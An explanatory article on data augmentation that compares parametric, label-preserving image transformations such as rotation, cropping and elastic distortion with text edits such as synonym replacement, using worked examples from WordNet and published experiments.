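# Why label-preserving transformations are hard to define for text, compared with image data augmentation

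## What is a label-preserving transformation?

Data augmentation is a machine learning technique in which engineers alter copies of their training examples and train the model on both the copies and the originals. The technique comes from computer vision, where alterations include rotating, cropping or brightening a photograph, and it has long been a standard step in training image classifiers. Researchers have had much more trouble finding text alterations they can trust.

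A training example is an input paired with a label, such as a photograph with the label "cat" or a film review with the label "positive". A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the training labels as closely as possible, in the hope that it will also label new inputs correctly. Labels are expensive because people have to supply them, and some tasks, such as medical imaging, require experts, as Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) note in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*.

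A model with millions of adjustable numbers, trained on few examples, can match every training label by learning coincidental patterns. If every cat in the training images sits on a sofa, the model can use the sofa to predict "cat". This is called overfitting. *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, 2019) describes the usual way to detect it, which is to plot the error on the training examples and on a held-out set during training, and look for the point where the held-out error starts to rise while the training error still falls. Methods for reducing overfitting are called regularisation. One example is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Data augmentation is also a form of regularisation, but it changes the training data instead of the network.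 Engineers also use it to make models robust, meaning that they stay accurate when inputs vary in ways that should not matter, such as lighting, camera angle or typing errors.

*A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a procedure that takes a training pair (x, y), draws a transformation T at random from a set that should not change the category, and adds the pair (Tx, y) to the training data. Nobody labels Tx separately, so the method takes little work, but if T has changed the correct label, the model trains on a wrong one.

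### The definition

Write f for the correct labelling, the rule that gives each input its right label, and Tₐ for a transformation with an adjustable setting a, such as rotation by a degrees. The transformation is label-preserving if

f(Tₐ(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every a in an allowed range.

The transformation is also parametric when Tₐ is given by a formula with adjustable numbers, as with rotation. Engineers can't check the condition by computing f, because if they had a program for f, they wouldn't need to train a classifier. They rely instead on what they know about the task, for example that a slightly rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

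Label preservation is a property of the task and does not depend on any trained model. The corresponding property of a model is invariance, which Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, write as h(gx) = h(x), where h is the classifier and g is any of the transformations being considered. A car that has been rotated and recoloured is still a car, so a classifier that gives it a different label lacks this invariance. Augmentation trains h on transformed examples so that it learns a regularity the true labelling function f already has.

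"Every input" should mean every input that occurs naturally, such as a digit written more or less upright. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar suggest that rotations of up to about 20 degrees either way can be useful for handwritten digits. If the condition also covered the rotated images, a 6 rotated by 20 degrees would have to keep its label when rotated by another 20, and after nine steps it would be a 9. Any range of rotations, however narrow, would fail the condition for the same reason. Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining invariance over the inputs that the data distribution can produce. Repeated transformations can also change a text's label. Coulombe (2018), in *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs*, allows at most two transformations in a row, a rule of thumb he names after the telephone game, in which children whisper a sentence down a line and compare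 the result with the original.

Some inputs have no single right label. If seven annotators in ten read a scrawled digit as a 4 and the other three as a 9, a function f that returns one answer misdescribes the case. A probabilistic version of the definition deals with this:

P(y | x) = P(y | T(x)).

In words, the probability of each label is the same for the transformed input as for the original, so the odds for the scrawled digit stay at seven to three. *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) uses this equality to define a "label invariant augmentation". Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020) also use it in *WeMix*, and add that the distribution of the inputs may change. For example, an augmented dataset can contain far more dim photographs than the original dataset, provided that each one has the same label probabilities as the photograph it was made from. *WeMix* contrasts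 this with methods such as mixup, which blends two examples and their labels.

The probabilistic version is stricter in one respect. If a clear 4 is blurred until annotators hesitate, the best single answer may still be 4, which leaves the value of f unchanged. The blur still fails to preserve the label under the probabilistic version, because it changes the probability of each answer.

### Safety

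Hardly any transformation in use meets either condition exactly. Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, call it unrealistic to assume that every transformation keeps the label of every data point. They make the weaker assumption that a transformed input either keeps its label or falls into a "null class" of inputs that no longer look like real data. Their reason is that ordinary operations on photographs almost never turn a plane into a car but often make it unrecognisable. They also applied the method to text with some success, but the assumption suits sentences less well, since swapping one word can produce a natural sentence with the opposite label.

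The working notion in the literature is safety, which Shorten and Khoshgoftaar define as the likelihood that a transformation preserves the label. Formally, this is the probability that f(Tₐ(x)) = f(x) when x is drawn from the data and a from the chosen range. Safety therefore depends on the dataset, the task and the range of settings as well as the transformation. The strict definition requires a safety of exactly 1. Rotations and flips are generally safe for telling cats from dogs but unsafe for telling 6 from 9. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of moving a picture upwards, which is safe for a few pixels but pushes the object out of the frame if the shift is large enough. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar hold that any image operation will change labels at some strength.

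Engineers want a transformation that changes the input a good deal but keeps the label. High safety alone is not enough, because an exact copy of the original has a safety of 1 and adds nothing the model has not already seen.

### A photograph and a sentence

A label-preserving transformation is easy to use when it can be written as a formula, applies to any input, has an adjustable strength, and produces results that nobody needs to check one by one.

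Changing the brightness of a photograph usually preserves its label. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, usually between 0 and 255, which record the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. A program can change the brightness by adding a constant a to every number, positive to brighten or negative to darken, and clipping the results to that range. The same line of code works on a picture of a cat, a lorry or a chest X-ray. The constant a sets the strength of the transformation, and the picture changes steadily with it. A very dark picture shows nothing, so not every setting is safe. But an engineer can find a sensible range by looking at a few dozen pictures, then apply the formula to a million others without checking them. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar warn that for some other image operations, including shifts and random crops, a person has to look at the output.

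Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, considers replacing one word in "the actors are fantastic", a sentence from a collection of film reviews with the label "positive", with another word that fits the gap. Changing "actors" to "movies", "stories" or "songs" leaves the sentence positive. Replacing "fantastic" can make it negative, because a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely at a given position, often gives high probability to "bad" and "terrible" there as well as to "good". Replacing "the" can also change the label, since one of the ten most likely replacements his model found was "no", which gives "no actors are fantastic".

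This edit is harder to make than the brightness change because "fantastic" has no numeric value to which one could add a constant. The replacement has to come from a dictionary or a second model. Kobayashi observes that synonym dictionaries cover only a small part of the vocabulary, because few words have a true equivalent. For "actor", the lexical database WordNet offers "histrion", "player", "thespian" and "role player", and under another sense of the word "doer" and "worker". The number of changed words is a poor measure of the edit's strength, since changing one word in four reversed the label in one case and left it unchanged in another. A person or another program therefore has to check whether each result keeps its label.

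Text does have some parametric transformations. Wei and Zou (2019) define several in *EDA*, short for "easy data augmentation", including one that deletes each word of a sentence with probability p. This rule runs on any sentence, and p sets its strength. It turned "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life". But the rule doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because it treats every word alike and labels often depend on a single word. Bayer and colleagues give the example of adding "not", and deleting a "not" can change the label in the same way.

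Some text edits are safe. Coulombe lists rules, such as turning "I am" into "I'm", that preserve meaning and need no judgement. Some are safe in only one direction, since "he is" can become "he's", but a program that expands "he's" has to choose between "he is" and "he has". Tran (2026), in *perturber*, measured how well many kinds of edit preserve meaning, which earlier tools had mostly assumed they do. He catalogued 68 alterations and had a large language model compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model judged the meaning the same in every case for changes of layout, for equivalent conventions such as styles of quotation mark, and for extra spaces or line breaks at either end. For edits to words, such as typing errors, synonyms and dropped function words, the rate was 0.74. An edit may change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, so 0.74 probably understates how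 safe these edits are in an ordinary classification task. The alterations with perfect scores can teach a model to ignore stray spaces, but not that "superb" and "excellent" both signal praise.

### The complaint in the literature

Researchers have long noted that label-preserving transformations are hard to define for text. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, rejected the signal transformations common in image and speech recognition because the exact order of characters can carry syntax and meaning. They thought human rephrasing would be best, but it was too expensive for datasets of their size, so they replaced words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Kobayashi wrote that it is very difficult to find universal rules that guarantee the quality of the new data and work across domains. Wei and Zou wrote that universal methods for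 text had not been explored thoroughly because general rules are difficult to find. They asked, "how can we generate sentences for augmentation without changing their true labels?" Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, note that it is easy to define a label-preserving change for an image (rotate it) or a recording (alter its speed), but hard for a sentence, because changing one word can change its meaning.

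In *On the Effects of Knowledge-Augmented Data in Word Embeddings*, Ramirez-Echavarria, Bikakis and colleagues (2020) compare text with images, which can be rotated, scaled or elastically distorted. Elastic distortion warps a handwritten digit by an adjustable amount to imitate the small oscillations of the muscles in a writer's hand. They say that the idea of a label-preserving transformation that can be described as a parametric function is "not clearly defined for text data". They think the problem is made worse by polysemy, where a single word has several related senses, and context dependence, where the meaning of a word or sentence depends on what surrounds it. Wei and Zou's example of synonym replacement shows both. It turned the "back roads of life" into the "backward road of life", although "backward" is a bad substitute for "back" before "roads", even if it works in some other sentences.

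The claim that label-preserving transformations are "not clearly defined" for text is stronger than the claim that they are hard to find, and taken literally it goes too far. The equation f(Tₐ(x)) = f(x) involves only inputs, labels and a setting, so it makes as much sense for sentences as for photographs. Text lacks a formula for Tₐ that satisfies the equation, exactly or approximately, while changing the wording enough to be useful for training. Ramirez-Echavarria and colleagues make the remark as background in a survey of earlier work and do not argue for it at length.

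Their own experiment did not use such a formula. They trained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, on 160 old books, a task with no labels in the ordinary sense. They looked up synonyms in WordNet and chose among them by how often each occurred in the books, so "jewel" might replace "gem" regardless of the sentence around it. The synonyms made distances between the embeddings agree better with human judgements of word similarity, but made no significant difference to accuracy when the team used the embeddings to sort news articles by topic.

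## How do parametric transformations help image classifiers, and when do they fail?

Brightening a photograph adds the same number to every pixel. The transformations that have mattered most to image classifiers move the pixels instead, and their formulas are nearly as short.

### Formulas for moving pixels

Rotation by an angle a about the centre of a picture sends the point (x, y) to the point (x′, y′), where

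x′ = x cos a − y sin a

y′ = x sin a + y cos a

This is the same as multiplying the vector (x, y) by the 2×2 matrix whose rows are (cos a, −sin a) and (sin a, cos a). At 20 degrees, a point 10 pixels to the right of the centre moves to about (9.4, 3.4). Such positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so for each pixel of the new picture, the program finds the matching place in the old one and averages the four surrounding values, giving more weight to the closer ones. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, give an example in which the matching place lies three quarters of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows. The grey levels are 3 and 7 in one row and 5 and 9 in the other. Interpolating along the rows gives 6 and 8, and the new pixel takes the value halfway between them, 7.

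Random resized crop cuts a random rectangle out of a picture and stretches it to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. For a picture of h by w pixels, the program draws a scale s, the share of the area to keep, and an aspect ratio r. The sides of the rectangle are

√(s·h·w·r) and √(s·h·w/r).

Multiplying the two sides cancels r and leaves s·h·w, so s alone sets the area and r alone sets the shape. The usual settings draw s between 0.08 and 1, with every value equally likely, and r between 3/4 and 4/3. For a 256 by 256 pixel picture, s = 0.25 and r = 4/3 give a rectangle of about 148 by 111, which the program places at random inside the picture. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) point out in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* that an object in the smallest crops can end up 12.5 times larger.

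Elastic distortion moves every pixel by a different amount, but moves neighbours by similar amounts. The program draws two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each pixel, one for the sideways shift and one for the vertical shift. Call these two fields of numbers u and v. It smooths each field by replacing every number with a weighted average of the numbers around it, using a bell curve of width σ for the weights. Then it rescales each field to a standard size and multiplies it by a strength α:

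Δx = α · rescale(smooth(u, σ)), Δy = α · rescale(smooth(v, σ))

new(x, y) = old(x + Δx(x, y), y + Δy(x, y))

With a very small σ, the pixels scatter independently and the picture breaks up. With a very large σ, they all move together, so the image simply shifts. Values in between bend the strokes of a digit as an unsteady hand would. Simard and colleagues got their best results on 29×29-pixel images with σ = 4 and α = 34.

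### Handwritten digits and ImageNet

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace the idea of deliberately distorting images back at least to 1992, when Baird built a program that took an image and some settings and returned a degraded copy.

In 2003, Simard and colleagues tested distortions on MNIST, a standard dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A simple two-layer neural network trained on the original images alone misread 1.6% of the test digits. Adding copies altered by affine transformations, which include shifts, rotations and skews, cut the error to 1.1%, and elastic distortion cut it to 0.7%.

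They also tried a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a filter that detects a stroke works wherever the stroke is. Even with this knowledge of images built in, the network still benefited from elastic copies. Its error rate was 0.6% with affine copies and 0.4% with elastic ones, a reduction of a third and the lowest rate on MNIST that the team knew of. The team published no result for this network without distortion, so it is unclear how much augmentation reduced its errors in total.

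Simard and colleagues found the method appealing because distorting a digit is easy, while writing a program that recognises digits despite distortion can be arbitrarily hard. A learning algorithm can learn to do this from the distorted images, and the finished classifier is no slower to run.

Augmentation became prominent for colour photographs in 2012 with the network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the 2012 paper) describes training this network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The network had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), about 50 for each training image, so overfitting was a serious risk. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels, cut from pictures of 256 by 256, and on the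 patches' mirror images, which by their count gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. Without these versions, the network overfitted so much that they would have needed a far smaller one. They also shifted the colours of each picture, which lowered the error rate by more than one percentage point. On test photographs, the network's first answer was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five answers did not include the correct class 17.0% of the time, both considerably better than earlier results.

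Those error rates reflect the whole system. Bouchacourt and colleagues isolated the effect of cropping by training the same convolutional network, a ResNet-18, on ImageNet with different augmentations. Its accuracy on new photographs was 63.49% with no augmentation and 70.05% with random resized crop. They then tested crop size and position separately. Crops of random size from the centre gave 67.84%, and crops of fixed size from random positions gave 67.93%. Simply shifting the picture by up to 30% gave 69.14%, most of the full gain. This surprised them, because convolutional networks are supposed to handle shifts already.

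They also kept the range of s at 0.08 to 1 but changed how often each value came up. When small crops dominated, so that the average crop covered about 16% of the picture, accuracy fell to 63.74%, hardly better than with no augmentation. The frequency of each setting therefore matters as well as the range.

### Averaging over an image's copies

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

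R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ)

The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. With augmentation, the program draws a random transformation g at each step and computes the loss on the altered copy gxᵢ. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising

R̄(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ average over g of L(θ, gxᵢ).

The program uses each random draw to estimate the direction in which to adjust θ, so it never computes the inner average in full. These estimates are right on average. In *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the program can choose a random set of transformations once, before training, and reuse it throughout. The size of the set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible transformations.

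Chen and colleagues call the set of all transformed copies gx of an image x its orbit. The term comes from the study of groups, which are sets of transformations where any two can be combined into a third and each can be undone by another. Rotations form a group, and the orbit of a photograph under rotation is that photograph at every angle. Crops do not form a group because no crop can restore the part that was cut off, just as no rule can restore a word deleted from a sentence. Their main results on variance still hold for crops, but the full theory of orbits does not.

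The theory starts from exact invariance, the assumption that a transformed picture with its label is exactly as likely to occur in the data as the original with that label. Averaging over the orbit then leaves the expected loss of any model unchanged, and splits its variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between orbits + average variance within orbits.

Training on the averaged loss removes the second part.

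Suppose the only transformation is a mirror flip, and the world contains two photographs and their mirror images, all four equally common. A fixed model has losses of 0.9 and 0.5 on the first photograph and its mirror image, and 0.4 and 0.2 on the second pair. The mean loss is 0.5, so the total variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.065. The average losses of the two pairs are 0.7 and 0.3, which have a variance of 0.040. Each loss lies 0.2 from its pair's average in the first pair and 0.1 in the second, so the variances within pairs are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025. The variance between pairs and the average variance within pairs add up to the total, 0.040 + 0.025 = 0.065.

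Estimating this model's loss from n random pictures gives a variance of 0.065/n. Averaging the loss over each picture and its mirror image reduces the variance to 0.040/n, so 100 pictures with flips give about as precise an estimate as 162 without them. The variance that flips remove comes only from which way round each photograph happened to be taken, and a model trained without flips can overfit to this accident of the sample.

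Chen and colleagues connect this to overfitting more directly through Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of models can match its losses to random plus and minus signs, and so how easily it can fit noise. Under exact invariance, averaging over orbits never increases this complexity. They also show that the gain depends on how much the gradient, the direction of adjustment, varies within an orbit. If the model already responds the same way to a picture and all its copies, augmentation has no variation to average out.

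Augmentation does not guarantee an invariant model. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) explain that it minimises an average loss, which can be low even if the model treats some copies differently from others. They prove that augmentation does produce invariance for a linear model with a suitable loss, and show by experiment that the invariance a neural network learns can break down on data unlike its training set. Processing every copy of an input and averaging the results guarantees invariance, but takes more computation for each answer. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured invariance in networks trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and has no convolutions. Most of the invariance came from the training photographs. Standard augmentation added a little for shifts and almost none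 for changes of scale, even though random resized crop changes the scale of every picture.

### When the copies are not quite like real data

Exact invariance is rare. Cars in photographs are usually the right way up, and text never reads backwards unless someone has flipped the image. In the flip example, suppose that four pictures in five now show the original side, with losses of 0.9 and 0.4 (average 0.65), and one in five shows the mirror image, with losses of 0.5 and 0.2 (average 0.35). The true average loss is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Averaging over flips still gives 0.5, because it counts both sides equally. The difference of 0.09 is a bias, and collecting more photographs does not reduce it.

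Whether flipping helps now depends on the number of photographs, n. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, which is 0.0689/n without flips and 0.040/n + 0.0081 with them. Flipping lowers the error from 0.0230 to 0.0214 with three photographs but raises it from 0.0172 to 0.0181 with four. Augmentation is most useful when data are scarce, and an imperfect transformation can become harmful as the amount of data grows.

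Chen and colleagues prove a general version. They measure how much a transformation changes the data with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. The bias is at most the average Wasserstein distance between the losses on the original and transformed data. In the flip example, this bound is exactly 0.09. For estimators in general, augmentation reduces the squared error by the variance within orbits, plus or minus a term that shrinks to zero as the invariance becomes exact.

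In the example, the flip preserves every label but still causes a bias, because it changes how common each kind of picture is. This bias is not a fault if the model will have to handle mirror images as often as originals, since 0.5 is then the more relevant figure. A transformation that changes labels is worse, because it teaches the model a wrong answer for the altered picture, and that answer is wrong whatever pictures the model is tested on.

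### Accuracy and robustness

Less overfitting and more robustness are separate gains, and they often come from different transformations.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation on overfitting using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 with no augmentation, with random mirror flips, and with both random crops and flips, and repeated the experiment 15 times. Augmentation raised accuracy on the test photographs, and it helped more when they trained on only half the data. We would expect this if the gain comes from less overfitting, since a small training set is easier to memorise.

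To measure robustness, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested models on clean photographs and on a benchmark of the same photographs damaged in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity (*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*). They trained all their CIFAR-10 models with mirror flips, and most with one further augmentation.

| Added to mirror flips | Accuracy on clean photographs | Average accuracy on damaged photographs |
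|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.92% | 72.98% |
| Random crops | 95.09% | 73.40% |
| Random noise in one square patch | 94.32% | 81.37% |
| Random noise over the whole picture | 91.66% | 83.29% |

Random crops removed about a fifth of the errors on clean photographs but barely changed accuracy on damaged ones. Adding noise to the whole picture raised accuracy on damaged photographs by ten points and lowered it on clean ones by two. Some of the 19 kinds of damage are themselves noise, so training with noise partly prepares the classifier for the test. The benefit also varied with the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and fewer training images per class, patch noise improved accuracy on damaged photographs by about one point, little more than the variation between runs.

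Training with many transformations improved accuracy on both clean and damaged photographs. TrivialAugment, which applies one of 14 transformations to each picture, chosen at random and at a random strength, reached 96.42% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 86.78% on damaged ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised clean accuracy from 73.87% to 80.41%. These were fairly small networks trained from scratch on small datasets, the conditions under which augmentation should help most.

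### Turned digits and cropped cars

Rotating an image by 180 degrees moves every point (x, y) to (−x, −y), which turns a 6 into a 9. Training a digit classifier on rotations of every angle therefore gives it upside-down 6s labeled "6" that look the same as ordinary 9s labeled "9". If the two digits are equally common, half the images of any such shape have each label, so the classifier can do no better than give each label a 50% probability.

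Turning every 6 and 9 in a dataset upside down produces a collection of images that looks much like the original, but the original labels are now wrong. Chen and colleagues require that, for an image x with label y and a transformation g, the pair (gx, y) be as likely as (x, y). They note that this implies a weaker condition, that gx be as likely as x. The rotated digits show that the reverse does not hold, so checking only whether the altered images look real would miss the mistake. Whether the rotation is safe also depends on the class, since it leaves a 0 or an 8 unharmed.

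Crops fail in a less obvious way, by making an image look like a typical example of another class. The main example in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) is a photograph of a car cropped until only a wheel is visible. The training label is still "car", which isn't exactly wrong since the wheel belongs to a car, but ImageNet also has a "wheel" class. The model learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, and its accuracy on the "wheel" class falls.

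Such losses don't show up in average accuracy. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that random resized crop can lower accuracy on some ImageNet classes while raising it overall. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that strong cropping could lower accuracy on individual classes by up to 20% compared with milder settings.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much of this loss was real. They trained a ResNet-50, a deeper version of the network above, varying the minimum crop size from 8% to 100% of the picture. For each class, they compared accuracy at 8%, the strongest and usual setting, with the best accuracy at any setting. On the 50 worst-affected classes, accuracy at 8% was about 5 points lower. But many ImageNet photographs show several objects or fit several classes, and the original labels allow only one answer. An earlier project had collected multiple labels for the test photographs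 by having people review suggestions from large vision models. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any of these labels as correct, the same 50 classes lost only about 1 point. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11.

The class "barn spider" shows how the original labels can mislead. Its accuracy on those labels fell from 63% to 47% as the crops got stronger, but the strongest crops gave the best result when scored against the multiple labels. The classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses" can hardly be told apart, and stronger cropping mostly changes which of the two the model predicts.

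Other mistakes were genuine. The team sorted the confusions in the worst-affected classes into four types:

- About 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- About 21% were between things that often appear together. A crop of a photograph with the label "academic gown" may show only the mortarboard.
- About 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning.
- About 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow, which look alike only in a close crop.

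When Kirichenko and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harmed, as Balestriero and colleagues had done earlier, average accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes dropped from 53.93% to 43.02%. Cropping the wheel photographs less does not stop cropped car photographs from looking like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced the cropping of classes such as "car", which the model wrongly predicted more often as crops got stronger. Adjusting 50 classes in this way raised the accuracy of the worst-hit group to 56.34% and left overall accuracy almost the same, at 76.68% against 76.79%. Weaker cropping for every class, with at least 60% of the picture kept, raised the worst-hit group's accuracy further, to 59.11%, but lowered overall accuracy by about two points. A small vision transformer showed the same kinds of confusion, and a similar adjustment to only ten classes raised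 the accuracy of its worst-hit group from 52.28% to 55.49%.

In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) tested how crop strength affected accuracy on each class. They cropped every training picture at a random position, removing a fixed share of its height and width, and enlarged the result to the original size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 76.4% when the crops removed 10% of each side, and fell to about 21% when they removed 70%, which leaves 10 by 10 pixels out of 32 by 32. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing pictures, accuracy on the class "sandal" was highest, at 99.4%, with 36% removed. Accuracy on "coat" began to fall from 86% at 10% removed and was close to zero at 43%, so no single crop strength suited both classes.

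Angelakis and Rass attribute these falls to crops that destroy the label, for example by leaving no recognisable part of a coat. That is probably only part of the cause. Their test images were uncropped, so a model trained on enlarged fragments also had to recognise objects at a size absent from its training data. Bouchacourt and colleagues cite a similar mismatch as a reason for their poor results with very small crops.

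### Lowering the label's confidence

If a strong transformation makes a picture hard to recognise, the training label can reflect that. Instead of "cat" with certainty, the model can train on "cat" with a probability of 0.8 and the rest spread over the other classes. This is called label smoothing, and in the adaptive version the probability depends on how strongly the program altered the picture. Earlier work had applied it to random crops. Siedel and colleagues extended it to other transformations, including random erasing, which covers a random rectangle of the picture with noise. If φ is the share of the picture that the rectangle hides and p is the probability of a correct guess by chance, one of their rules sets

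confidence in the original label = 1 − φ²(1 − p).

With ten classes, p is 0.1, so a half-hidden picture keeps its label with a confidence of 0.775, and a completely hidden one with 0.1. For rotation, noise and some other transformations, they also tried taking the confidence from experiments on how well people recognise altered pictures.

Adaptive label smoothing worked best when random cropping was the only transformation. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 76.58% to 78.01%, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 46.10% to 43.49%. It also allowed stronger random erasing. The gain disappeared with TrivialAugment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.62% with ordinary labels and 96.78% with the best adaptive rule, a difference within the variation between runs, and the more aggressive rules made the results worse. Adaptive smoothing helped with individual transformations from TrivialAugment's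 set, but the gain shrank and then reversed as the number of transformations grew. Applying it only to the three transformations that benefited most did not help either. Siedel and colleagues conclude that a varied mix of transformations regularises the model enough by itself.

Their rules give every class and every picture the same confidence at a given strength, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The coats and sandals suggest that this is often wrong, since the same crop can ruin one but not the other. Lower confidence also suits pictures that have become unrecognisable better than pictures that now show something else. A 6 turned upside down is a clear 9, and moving some of the label's probability from 6 to all the other digits would still leave the model with the wrong answer.

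## Why do polysemy and context make equivalent wordings hard to specify?

The closest text equivalent of slightly rotating an image is replacing a word with a synonym. Coulombe's rule of thumb is that replacing a word with a real synonym does not change the meaning. To apply this rule, a program has to determine which sense the word has in the sentence, which of its listed synonyms express that sense, what ending the replacement needs, whether the original word is part of a fixed expression, and whether the replacement has the same tone. Most of these questions arise from polysemy and context dependence, the two obstacles that Ramirez-Echavarria and colleagues named.

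### WordNet's synonym sets

Programs that replace words with synonyms usually take them from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups words that can express the same concept into a synset, short for "synonym set", and gives each synset a short definition. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a synset that contains "chump", "fool", "gull", "mark", "patsy", "sucker", "mug" and two phrases, all meaning a person who is easy to take advantage of. "Gull" and "mug" also belong to other synsets, because a gull is also a seabird and a mug is also a cup. Each synset that a word belongs to counts as one of its senses.

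WordNet 3.0 contains 155,287 words, according to its *wnstats* documentation. Only 17% have more than one sense, but these include many of the most common words. The noun "bass" has 8 senses and the noun "field" has 17. "Back" has 28, of which 9 are nouns, 10 verbs, 3 adjectives and 6 adverbs. Verbs are more often ambiguous than nouns, with 46% having more than one sense and those averaging 3.57 senses each. Larger dictionaries list more senses, and *Webster's Third* gives "set" 223.

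Synonyms are scarce. WordNet has 206,941 word-sense pairs and 117,659 synsets, an average of 1.76 words per synset. Many senses therefore have no synonym, including 15 of the 28 senses of "back".

Some words have unrelated meanings, which linguists call homonymy. For example, a river bank and a bank that lends money share only a spelling. Polysemy in the narrow sense covers related meanings. A school can be a building, the people who run it or its sports team, so "the school won the cup" can become "the team won the cup", but "the school has a flat roof" cannot become "the team has a flat roof". WordNet does not mark the difference between homonymy and polysemy, so *Homonymy Information for English WordNet (2022)* adds it by matching WordNet's entries with those of the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Related senses are harder for a program to handle because the boundaries between them are not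 sharp.

Nobody can say exactly how many senses a word has. Jurafsky and Martin describe one test that joins two uses of a word in a single sentence. An airline can serve breakfast or serve Philadelphia, but "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which suggests that "serve" has two senses here. They add that dictionaries tend to draw very fine distinctions to help learners, and that programs often don't need such fine ones.

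### Two replacements of "back"

Wei and Zou's program, which replaced words with random synonyms, changed "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" to "A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life". Replacing "back" with "backward" was a mistake, as were the changes from "sad" to "lamentable" and from "roads" to "road".

WordNet lists "backward" as a synonym of "back" only as an adverb, as in "he moved back", but the sentence needs an adjective. "Roads" also became "road", probably because WordNet stores words in their dictionary form, so a program looking up "roads" gets "road" as if it were a different word. WordNet lists "lamentable" under the sense of "sad" that means bad or unfortunate, as in "a sad state of affairs". A sad comedy may be moving, but a lamentable comedy sounds like a failure. The sentence comes from a film review,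 so this change is the most likely to affect the label, although "superior" probably still makes the review positive.

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, give another example. "Rear" is a synonym of the noun "back", so a program that ignores parts of speech could turn "to back the government" into "to rear the government", even though the verb "rear" means to raise a child or animal. They therefore looked only for synonyms that matched the word's part of speech in the sentence.

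This check would have ruled out "backward" in the film review, but the resulting sentence would still have been poor. WordNet's only synonyms for the adjective "back" are "hind" and "hinder", as in an animal's back legs, so the result would be "the hind roads of life". The closest adjective sense, "located at the back", as in "the back yard", has no synonyms. Even that sense is not quite right, since back roads are minor roads away from the main ones and need not be at the back of anything. A person would probably write "byways", but a program that works through the sentence one word at a time cannot find this answer because it replaces both words at once.

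### The candidates for one short sentence

The sentence "They back the government" has two words worth replacing. WordNet has 29 different synonyms for "back" across all its senses and 8 for "government". Since each word can also be kept, there are 30 × 9 = 270 possible sentences, including the original. A program can narrow the choice by using only synonyms with the right part of speech, or only those listed under the right sense.

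| Synonyms allowed | For "back" | For "government" | New sentences | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From every sense | 29 | 8 | 269 | They dorsum the politics |
| Right part of speech | 12 | 8 | 116 | They punt the political science |
| Right sense | 5 | 2 | 17 | They plump for the regime |

A strict reader would probably accept only "They support the government" and "They endorse the government", which is less than 1% of the 269 candidates. A generous reader might also accept "authorities" and "regime" for "government", which brings the total to 8 sentences, or 3%. Choosing the right sense for both words raises the share to between 12% and 47%, so more than half of the remaining candidates are still unusable.

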